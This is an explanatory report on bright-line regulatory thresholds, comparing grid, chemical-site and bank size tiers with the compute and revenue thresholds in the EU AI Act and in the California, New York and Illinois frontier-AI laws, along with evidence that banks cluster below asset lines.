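# Bright-line risk tiers for AI: what happens at the threshold

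## What is a consequence-based tier, and why do regulators draw fixed lines?

A consequence-based tier is a class of firms, facilities or systems subject to set duties because of the harm their failure or misuse could cause. Regulators create such tiers where serious failures are rare but can do great harm, and where supervising everyone with the same intensity would waste effort on the harmless. Banking, chemical and electricity regulators have worked this way for years, and legislators have more recently applied the method to artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

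Potential harm is hard to observe before it happens, so regulators measure a proxy for it, such as a bank's assets, a power plant's megawatts, the tonnes of a chemical on a site, or the computation used to develop an AI model. The threshold is the fixed value of the proxy at which a firm or facility moves from one tier to the next. If crossing the threshold by any amount makes a firm's total obligations jump, the threshold is a cliff.

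### Three older systems

Thresholds for AI are too new to have left much of a record. Three older systems have one.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, sorts the computer systems that control plants and transmission lines into low, medium and high impact. The rating determines which cybersecurity standards apply. A group of generating units at one plant can reach the medium tier at 1,500 megawatts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) approves a threshold of 6,000 points for control centres that run transmission lines, with higher-voltage lines counting for more points. Owners of medium-impact plants must inventory their programmable devices and work out which ones the standards cover, while owners of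 low-impact plants need not list individual devices. *Identifying CIP Version 5 Assets in Generation* (2014), a Power Magazine article by two Honeywell specialists, ties a plant's cost of compliance directly to the number of devices in scope.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme of the US Department of Homeland Security, ran from 2007 until its legal authority expired in July 2023. Officials sorted facilities mainly by the quantity and concentration of the dangerous chemicals they held. By 2023, officials had rated about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a review by GAO, the congressional auditor. A high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, admit inspectors, and check staff and unescorted visitors for terrorist ties.

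After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put US bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in total assets under stricter supervision, a threshold that Congress later raised. These banks faced stress tests, liquidity requirements, limits on their exposure to any one counterparty, and a duty to write a "living will" for their own orderly closure. A handful of the largest also face higher capital requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) describes how regulators identify banks of global importance with a score based on 12 indicators, including size, complexity and links to other institutions.

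### Where error enters between harm and duty

In each of these systems, a regulator estimates potential harm, chooses a proxy for it, draws a line on the proxy, and attaches duties to whatever lies above the line.

The estimate of harm depends on which accident or attack the regulator has in mind. If a grid regulator rates each control system by the damage its own loss would do, the rating misses an attack on many small systems at once. For that reason, FERC (2026) approved extra controls for the lowest tier, including checks on the identity of remote users. A consequence-based tier also leaves out the probability of failure, which a regulator needs to know to limit expected losses. Small banks do less damage when they fail, but W. Blake Marsh of the Kansas City Fed pointed out in *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?* (2025) that they may fail more often, because their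 branches and loans are concentrated in one region or line of business. Many small banks failed in the 1980s, when a collapse in oil prices hit the south-western United States.

The proxy introduces its own errors. The Congressional Research Service notes that many economists think banks described as "too big to fail" are really too complex or too interdependent to fail. Size correlates imperfectly with both, but regulators use it because total assets are easy to read off a balance sheet and interdependence is not. Someone, often the regulated firm, also has to measure the proxy on a particular day.

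Regulators then have to choose where to draw the line. In June 2017 the US banks nearest the $50 billion mark held about $50, $65, $72, $87, $94 and $101 billion in assets, and the researchers found no natural break among them that separated banks with clearly different risks. The 12-indicator score did not produce one either. Unlike most thresholds, NERC's line for control centres came out of a field test. But the test covered 22 entities on both sides of the 6,000-point mark, and none of them showed an effect on the grid that would merit a medium rating. The test by itself therefore does not explain why the line is at 6,000 and not somewhat higher.

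Duties are the last link, and how their cost varies with firm size matters a good deal near the line. *Does Size Matter* (Bradford, 2004) models the cost of a regulation as a fixed part plus a part that grows with size. The fixed part arises because every firm, large or small, must read the rule, redesign its process and set up its reporting. The benefit of regulating a firm tends to grow in proportion to its size. Suppose compliance costs $4 million plus $20,000 per unit of size, and the public gains $60,000 per unit. Regulation then breaks even at 100 units, where cost and benefit are both $6 million. Below that size it costs more than it yields, so a sensible regulator exempts smaller firms, which is the economic case for having tiers.

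In the same example, a firm with 99 units pays nothing and a firm with 100 units pays $6 million, even though the regulator has put the line in exactly the right place. Applying the duty only to the units above the line would avoid much of this cliff, but many duties can't be divided that way. Half a security plan, for example, would not protect anyone. Bradford himself became less certain of the case for exemptions once he counted the cost of administering them.

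### Six facilities and one line

Suppose a regulator wants its upper tier to hold every chemical site that scores 50 or more for potential harm, on a scale from 0 to 100. It can see only the tonnes each site stores, so it uses tonnage as a proxy. The true scores for six invented sites are as follows.

| Site | Tonnes stored (proxy) | Potential harm | Belongs in upper tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | No |
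| B | 30 | 70 | Yes |
| C | 40 | 20 | No |
| D | 60 | 55 | Yes |
| E | 80 | 30 | No |
| F | 120 | 95 | Yes |

A fixed line based on the size of a site's stock can lead to two kinds of mistake. Wrong exclusion leaves a dangerous site without duties, which could happen to Site B because it keeps only a small stock, even though it is next to a town. Wrong inclusion puts duties on a site whose potential harm does not justify them. This could happen to Site E, which keeps a large stock of something milder in open country.

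| Line drawn at | Upper tier | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | F | none | B, D |
| 70 tonnes | E, F | E | B, D |
| 50 tonnes | D, E, F | E | B |
| 35 tonnes | C, D, E, F | C, E | B |
| 20 tonnes | B, C, D, E, F | C, E | none |

Every possible line misclassifies at least two sites. B stores less than C and E but threatens more people, so any line low enough to cover B also covers C and E. Only a better proxy, such as tonnes weighted by toxicity and the number of people living nearby, could remove that error.

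Lines at 100, 50 and 20 tonnes produce the same number of mistakes, so the choice among them depends on which kind of mistake is worse. If missing a dangerous site is five times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the line at 20 scores 2, the line at 50 scores 6 and the line at 100 scores 10, where lower is better. If burdening a harmless site is three times as bad as missing a dangerous one, the order reverses and the line at 100 is best. The ratio is a value judgement that regulators cannot derive from the data, and in most threshold disputes it goes unstated.

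### Rules against case-by-case judgement

Instead of drawing a line, a regulator could judge each site on its merits, and would then presumably catch B and exempt E. Lawyers treat this as a choice between rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, and standards, whose content officials decide afterwards. A fixed line is a generalisation that applies even to cases where it is false.

Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) examines how precise a rule should be, using the US rule that required commercial pilots to stop flying at 60. The age limit is clear, but it grounds many pilots who could safely continue and may keep some who should stop. A rule against pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk" fits the purpose better, though two officials will read it differently. Detailed tables of eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might sort pilots accurately but would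 be hard to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit recreates the problem. An exception for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, while one for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but doesn't test whether they can fly safely.

Tiers come in the same forms. The $50 billion line is like the age limit, a power to designate any "systemically important" firm is like the unreasonable-risk rule, and the 12-indicator bank score is like the tables.

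A simple line lets a firm know in advance where it stands. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that people are more likely to follow the law when they can work out at little expense how it applies to them. Rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule saves money when there are many cases. Sorting 45,000 chemical facilities one at a time would be slow and expensive, but a rule saves much less for a regulator who oversees a few dozen large banks or a handful of leading AI developers. Diver similarly observed that when licensing decisions are few and each one is complex, accuracy deserves more weight and clarity less.

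With a fixed line, regulators also treat like cases alike, whichever official is in charge. But this consistency is only as valuable as the proxy the line uses. Diver's counterexample is a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which officials could apply consistently even though surnames have no bearing on safety.

Fixed lines also spare the regulator a fight over each firm. Dodd-Frank gave a council of US regulators the power to designate individual nonbank financial firms as systemically important. About 43 such US firms had more than $50 billion in assets in 2016. The council designated four. A court threw out MetLife's designation, and the council withdrew those of AIG and GE Capital, which left one by the end of 2017. The withdrawals may mean that the firms had changed, not that the council had erred, but this is still a thin result for seven years of case-by-case power. Under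 a fixed line, lobbying shifts to the line itself. By 2017 Congress had several bills before it to raise or replace the $50 billion figure. Diver expected arbitrary rules to attract such demands for change, and noted that handling petitions for waivers can eat up the savings.

Case-by-case judgement, by contrast, can be more accurate, because an official can take the town next to site B into account. It also gives firms less reason to trim a single number, since the outcome doesn't depend on any one number. But officials can misapply a vague standard as easily as drafters can misplace a line, and a firm that knows its own risks better than the regulator can choose which facts to present. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) favoured letting officials and citizens revise rules and make them less rigid. Many regulators now combine the two methods by setting a numerical line for most firms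 and keeping the power to designate a dangerous firm that falls below it.

Diver concluded, correctly, that the right degree of precision differs from rule to rule, so regulators still have to decide how precise each tier should be. The case for a fixed line is stronger when there are many cases, the proxy tracks harm closely and firms cannot easily change the proxy without changing the harm. Regulators need evidence to judge whether those conditions hold.

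### What a regulator needs to know about a line

To see whether firms adjust to a threshold, economists look for clustering, meaning more firms just below it than they would expect if it didn't exist. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) collects earlier findings from several fields, including US companies that stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting and distortions around a French labour-law threshold at fifty employees.

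Getting below the line doesn't always reduce harm. If site D cuts its stock from 60 tonnes to 49, just under the 50-tonne line, and harm falls in proportion, its score drops from 55 to about 45 and it no longer belongs in the upper tier. If D instead moves 11 tonnes to a rented yard next door, the town is no safer. Even a firm that really shrinks can cause more harm, because it escapes the safeguards. In Kaplow's model of this case, each unit of output causes harm h_N when the firm is exempt and a smaller harm h_R when it is regulated. A firm that drops from regulated output q to exempt output e therefore reduces total harm only if h_N × e is less than h_R × q. With h_N at 1 and h_R at 0.6, a fall from 100 units to 50 lowers harm from 60 to 50, while a fall to 80 units raises it to 80. Counting lost output and saved compliance costs too, Kaplow found that a firm's incentive to shrink below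 the line can be either too weak or too strong for society's good.

A fixed line can misclassify sites even when nobody adjusts to it, as it does with sites B and E. Outside an invented example the true harm is unknown, so researchers usually compare a crude proxy with a finer one. Marsh did this for US community banks, comparing the common cut-off of $10 billion in assets with a definition from the federal deposit insurer that also considers a bank's geography, loan mix and business model. The two now differ by 204 banks, mostly specialty lenders. On that basis he judged that simple asset thresholds may strike the best balance, because a precise definition requires more data and leads to more disputes. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since both definitions rely partly on size and neither measures the damage a failure would do.

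A fixed line can change in meaning over time. In the 1980s the same two definitions differed by about 2,000 banks, because the $10 billion cutoff was far above the size of a typical bank and included many that the finer definition excluded. Decades of mergers and nominal growth closed most of the gap, while the cutoff stayed at $10 billion.

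## Which thresholds decide what AI developers must do?

Four laws in the European Union and the United States use fixed thresholds to classify AI developers or their models. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four use training compute as a proxy for danger. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The three state laws also set thresholds for the developer's revenue.

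The EU's upper training-compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is a hundred times its lower one, and the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois is ten times higher again. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is above both EU thresholds but is not a "frontier model" in any of those states.

### Training compute in the EU

The AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines identify these models by whether they were trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, can generate language, images or video, and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The compute threshold is only a guide, since a smaller model may still qualify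 if it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines leave undefined, and a larger one may not qualify if it does a single job such as modelling the weather.

Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the amended articles, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence need not supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies.

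The EU AI Act's upper tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (European Commission online edition), a model falls into this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with technical tools and benchmarks. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left that figure unchanged.

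*Article 52*, in the same Commission edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, so a company may have to give notice before a large training run has finished. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics mean that it exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if it cannot substantiate the argument, the Commission must reject it and treat the model as a systemic-risk model.

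The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier when its compute is below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the Commission's published answers on general-purpose models. The US financial council held a similar residual power to designate nonbank firms. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

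Once a model is in the upper tier, its provider has to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties come on top of the documentation duties. The open-source exemption ends at the same point, so the provider of an open model must start supplying technical documentation and information for other companies at the same time as it takes on the four new duties.

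Providers have had to comply with the rules since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require risk mitigation, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, with the formal powers in reserve. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

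### Training compute in the United States

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 brought the 10^26 figure into US policy by requiring developers to report to the federal government on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later executive order on a voluntary regime for frontier models contains no compute figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

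California's legislators kept the older threshold in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). "Foundation model" means much the same as the EU's "general-purpose model". Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

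The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. A lab that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a first run and stops there has no frontier model. If it later uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the improved model exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does by itself.

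A developer can also be covered before it finishes training a model. California's law covers a person who has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. New York's definition, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, is the same. Illinois also covers a developer that has only started training, but its definition omits the words about intention.

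New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world.

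Developers that cross only the compute threshold have fairly light duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours in all three states. Developers may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois protect safety staff who report dangers.

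### Revenue

The heavier state duties depend on revenue as well as compute. In all three states, a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI. Affiliates include a parent company and any other companies under the same control, so a small lab inside a big retail group would count as large, while an independent lab with an identical model might not.

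A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten topics, including cybersecurity, incident response and the risks of using models internally before release. The developer must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also include summaries of its risk assessments in each transparency report and send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, by default every three months.

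New York adopted the same thresholds in two steps. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the entire original article. Under the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, a large developer must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

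Illinois requires a similar statement, renewed yearly, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors may see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework and audit duties start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes.

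The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three laws, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a required transparency report breaks the law without risking those fines, though in California an employee can still sue it for retaliation.

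For the developers it affects, crossing the $500 million revenue line adds more obligations than crossing the 10^26 FLOP line. Suppose two independent labs each have a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and one earned $490 million last year while the other earned $510 million. The first must publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. The second must do the same and also maintain a framework, summarise its risk assessments, and file ownership details in New York and Illinois. It can be fined in all three states, and from 2028 it will also need an auditor.

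It is less certain how much work crossing the threshold adds. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so much of their work was under way. A lab with revenue near $500 million may have less in place. It gets some warning, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, and Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days before the audit duty begins.

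### Users

None of these four laws sorts developers by number of users alone, although the EU considers user numbers when it designates a model. South Korea does have a user threshold. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the figures to a government decree, which set the compute threshold for safety duties at 10^26 FLOP. The decree also requires foreign companies to appoint a local representative if they pass any of several thresholds, including an average of a million daily users in the country.

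### Capability and intended use

The EU's upper tier is legally defined by capability, and compute is only evidence of it. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the tier if evaluation shows high-impact capabilities, and its provider has the same two weeks to notify. This rule is hard to apply while it is unclear which tests count. The AI Office has said it will clarify how it classifies models, drawing on work by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Until it does, the 10^25 threshold probably decides most cases.

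In the three states, large developers set their own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply. Each developer's framework must describe how it defines and tests these thresholds, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The statutes define the catastrophic harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. A developer that sets looser thresholds has less to comply with.

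The AI Act also has a "high-risk" class for AI systems, which depends on what a system is for, not on compute or revenue. It covers uses in employment, education and migration, for example. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

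### Who can change the line or reach below it

The three state laws have no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside all of them, however dangerous it turns out to be. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. For now, California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

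The states will also find it harder than the EU to change their thresholds. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, without a new law, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In its recommendations, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute and revenue do well on those criteria, but a more accurate and more complicated measure of danger might not.

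New York's new office will send its own recommendations starting in 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency starting in 2029. New York's office may write rules to implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements, but the law gives it no express power to change the 10^26 figure.

| Rule | Quantity measured | Line | Who counts | When measured | Duties above the line | Power to designate below it |
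|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute, with type and range of output | 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Providers that place models on the EU market | Over the model's training | Technical documentation, information for other companies, copyright policy, summary of training content | No separate power; a smaller model can qualify if it is general enough |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Training compute, as evidence of high-impact capabilities | More than 10^25 FLOP | Providers that place models on the EU market | Cumulatively; notice within two weeks of crossing, or of knowing that the model will cross | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Yes, the Commission |
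| California SB 53, from 1 January 2026 | Training compute; revenue for the upper tier | More than 10^26 FLOP; more than $500 million | Frontier developers; revenue includes affiliates | Compute from the start of training, with later modifications; revenue in the preceding calendar year | All: transparency report, incident reports in 15 days. Large: framework, risk summaries | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | All: transparency report, incident reports in 72 hours. Large: framework, risk summaries, ownership statement | None |
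| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California, without the wording on intended compute | All: transparency report, incident reports in 72 hours. Large: risk summaries, ownership statement; framework and annual audit from 2028 | None |

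## Do banks hold themselves just below a size threshold?

US banks have faced asset thresholds under the Dodd-Frank Act since 2010, long enough for economists to study how they behave near them. Banks cluster below the thresholds. The evidence for this is good at $10 billion but thinner at $50, $100 and $250 billion, where there are few banks. Most banks near $10 billion seem to have delayed crossing the threshold and then crossed it quickly, mainly by buying other banks.

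### Measuring the excess below the line

When banks cluster just below a size threshold, there are usually fewer banks than expected just above it, because the extra banks would otherwise have been there.

Nobody can observe how large banks would be without the threshold, so researchers have to estimate it. They can use bank sizes from before the rule took effect, or compare the threshold with round numbers such as $20 billion where no duty begins. They can also fit a smooth curve to the sizes of all banks, assuming that the number of banks falls steadily as size rises, and look for a bump near the threshold. A before-and-after comparison can pick up the effects of other changes, such as a financial crisis, and a fitted curve can mislead if its assumed shape is wrong. A result that holds up across several of these comparisons is fairly reliable.

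The $10 billion line is a good place to test this, because several rules changed for a bank that crossed it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began to examine the bank, using a 924-page manual. The fees it could charge merchants for debit-card payments fell to about half the earlier average. After four consecutive quarters above the line, it also had to run annual stress tests, which estimate its losses in a bad economy, and publish the results.

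*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post by Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, examined every quarterly observation of a bank with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, for roughly five years before and after the Act. Before the Act, 48% of these observations were below $10 billion, about what an even spread would give. Afterwards, 77% were. The same comparison showed no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion, or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

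The post also counted how often a bank with just under $10 billion spent the next four quarters above the line. This happened in 25 of 167 cases (15%) before the Act and 16 of 217 (7%) after it.

These counts include each bank once per quarter, so a bank that stays at $9.8 billion for three years counts twelve times. The statistical test behind the first comparison assumes that observations are independent, so the 99% confidence that Morgan and Yang report is probably too high. Even so, the rise from 48% to 77% at this one size is hard to attribute to chance.

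### When it pays to stay below

A short calculation shows which banks we should expect to stay below the threshold. Suppose a bank would choose size z if there were no threshold, and z is somewhat above the threshold T. Shrinking to T costs the bank some profit. The loss is tiny at first, because a bank's last few loans add little to its profit, and it grows faster the further the bank shrinks. A simple formula for this loss is k(ln(z/T))², where ln is the natural logarithm and k sets how steeply profit falls. Crossing the threshold costs a fixed amount F, however far past it the bank goes.

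The bank stays below when shrinking costs less than crossing:

k(ln(z/T))² < F

Dividing by k and taking the square root gives the condition

ln(z/T) < √(F/k)

To illustrate with invented numbers, let k = 1 and F = 0.04, so that crossing costs 4% of yearly profit. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, which is the natural logarithm of about 1.22, so firms that would prefer to be up to about 1.22 times the size of the line stay below it. If the line is at $10 billion, a bank that would prefer $11 billion gives up about 0.9% of its profit by shrinking and saves 4%, so it shrinks. A bank that would prefer $13 billion would give up nearly 7%, so it crosses.

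Because of the square root, lighter duties reduce clustering less than proportionally. If the regulator cuts the cost of crossing by three quarters, to 1% of profit, banks that would otherwise grow to as much as 1.11 times the line still stay below it. A regulator who sees clustering therefore can't conclude that the duties are heavy, since even a light duty will produce some if it starts all at once.

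The formula predicts no banks just above the line, but real data always show some. Banks can't control their size exactly because deposits come and go and asset prices move. Rules have also measured size differently. Dodd-Frank's stress tests used average assets over four quarters, while the debit-fee cap used year-end assets.

### Working backwards to the cost

If economists can tell from the shape of the bump how far above the line banks still hold back, they can also work out the cost of crossing. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) does this for Dodd-Frank. It treats the cost of regulation as a tax on profit and finds that the tax equals 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x), where x is ln(z/T) for the bank that would make the same profit whether it crossed or stayed below. When x is small, this is nearly x²/2, the formula above with k = 1/2.

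The largest bank that held itself below the $10 billion threshold would otherwise have had about $11 billion in assets, which implies that the duties cost as much as a 0.41% tax on profits. At $50 billion, where stricter capital and liquidity rules and living wills began, the largest such bank would have had about $52.4 billion, and the extra cost was equivalent to a 0.11% tax. Both costs are far below the 4% in the illustration, so the range of bank sizes that hold back is narrower.

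They also divided the number of banks just above each round number by the number of banks just below it, for 2001–2007 and for 2010–2018. A ratio near 1 means there were about as many banks just above the number as just below it.

| Assets | Did Dodd-Frank duties begin here? | Ratio before the Act | Ratio after the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Yes | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| $20 billion | No | 1.18 | 0.90 |
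| $30 billion | No | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| $40 billion | No | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| $50 billion | Yes | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The ratio fell much more at $10 billion than at any of the sizes without a rule. The evidence at $50 billion is less clear. The ratio there fell by about a third, but it also fell by about a quarter at $20 billion, where the rules did not change, and there were already fewer banks above $50 billion than below it before the Act. The full model distinguishes the sizes better, estimating a cost close to zero at $20 billion and $40 billion. Its estimate for $50 billion is still only a little over twice its standard error, compared with six times for $10 billion. Morgan and Yang, with less data, had found no systematic evidence either way at $50 billion or $250 billion.

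Congress relaxed many of these rules in 2018, which allowed a further test of the method. Over the next six quarters, the estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half, and the estimated cost at $50 billion almost disappeared. Some clustering remained at $10 billion, which is consistent with the cap on debit-card fees staying in place.

The costs are modest in dollars. A bank with $50 billion in assets earns about $800 million a year at the average profit rate, and the two costs together take 0.52% of that, or $4.16 million, enough to pay about 52 compliance officers. *Regulatory Tripwires*, a white paper critical of asset thresholds from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), mistakenly gives $4.16 million as the cost of crossing $50 billion alone, which accounts for a little under $0.9 million of the total.

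Banks' own estimates are higher. Alvero and colleagues converted several surveys and industry calculations into shares of profit and got 0.9% to 9.9%, with the highest coming from a survey of ten banks. Banks that want lighter rules have a reason to give large numbers. By contrast, when the researchers used ordinary accounting data to compare legal, audit and staff spending at banks above and below $10 billion, they found almost no increase. That comparison may miss costs, because banks can choose which side of the line to be on and some burdens, such as having to hold more capital, never appear as an expense. Estimates drawn from banks' behaviour avoid both problems, but they depend on the model having the right form.

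### Most banks wait and then cross

Banks clustered just below a threshold may have stopped growing for good or only paused, and the two look the same in data from a single date. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, tracked growth on both sides of $10 billion and found a pause. After the new rules were announced, banks slowed their growth as they approached the line, mainly by taking in new deposits more slowly. They then sped up as they crossed it, mainly by acquiring other banks.

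Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion in assets before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. This is the strongest evidence that few banks give up growth to avoid the rules.

The staying-below formula suggests why. The average bank in Alvero and colleagues' sample grew by about 7.7% a year. At that rate, a bank's natural size takes around 15 months to grow from $10 billion to $11 billion, the point where crossing becomes worthwhile. The bank would then want to jump from just under $10 billion to $11 billion or more, and the quickest way to do that is to buy another bank. A large purchase also spreads the fixed cost of the new duties over more assets.

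The pause slowed the growth of banks' investment portfolios and lowered their return on assets. The acquisitions that followed involved larger and riskier banks than before. These riskier acquisitions matter more for safety, since the threshold may have pushed some growth out of ordinary lending and into mergers that are harder to manage.

It is less certain whether customers lost out. Ballew and colleagues found no change in small-business lending or in loan rates, and concluded that banks had reduced their securities rather than their loans. A 2018 study by Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found slower loan growth at banks between $7 billion and $10 billion than at smaller ones, and higher rates on large loans shared among several lenders. Ballew and colleagues argue that these shared loans are concentrated in the very largest banks and are therefore weak evidence about lending in general. Their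 growth results also lose statistical significance when they compare each bank only with itself over time, although the size of the effect hardly changes.

A banking group can't stay below the $10 billion threshold by splitting into several banks of $9 billion each, because the rules count the whole group's assets. Splitting would be like the chemical site in the earlier example moving its stock to a rented yard next door. ICLE points to one way around the cap on debit-card fees, though. Financial-technology companies can build their business around a bank below the threshold, whose fees are not capped.

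### What happened when regulators moved the lines

Clustering just below a threshold is better evidence of avoidance if it appears and disappears with the rule than if the threshold never changes. Changes to US rules make it possible to test for this. The 2018 law raised the general threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve choose to apply the stricter rules from $100 billion. In 2019 regulators replaced the single class of large banks with four categories, which came into force in 2020. The main thresholds are $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, and the top category is for globally important banks, which also face capital surcharges. Each threshold adds fewer duties than the old $50 billion one did.

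Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*, compared the sizes of large banks in 2016–2019 with those in 2020–2023. In the earlier period, about 75% of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion, and that share fell in the later period. Banks between $80 billion and $120 billion were spread fairly evenly in the earlier period, but in the later one they clustered just below the new $100 billion threshold.

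| Line | What changed from 2020 | Clustering below the line | Upward crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Regulators removed it | Eased | Rate roughly doubled |
| $100 billion | New line | Appeared | 4 banks before, 5 after |
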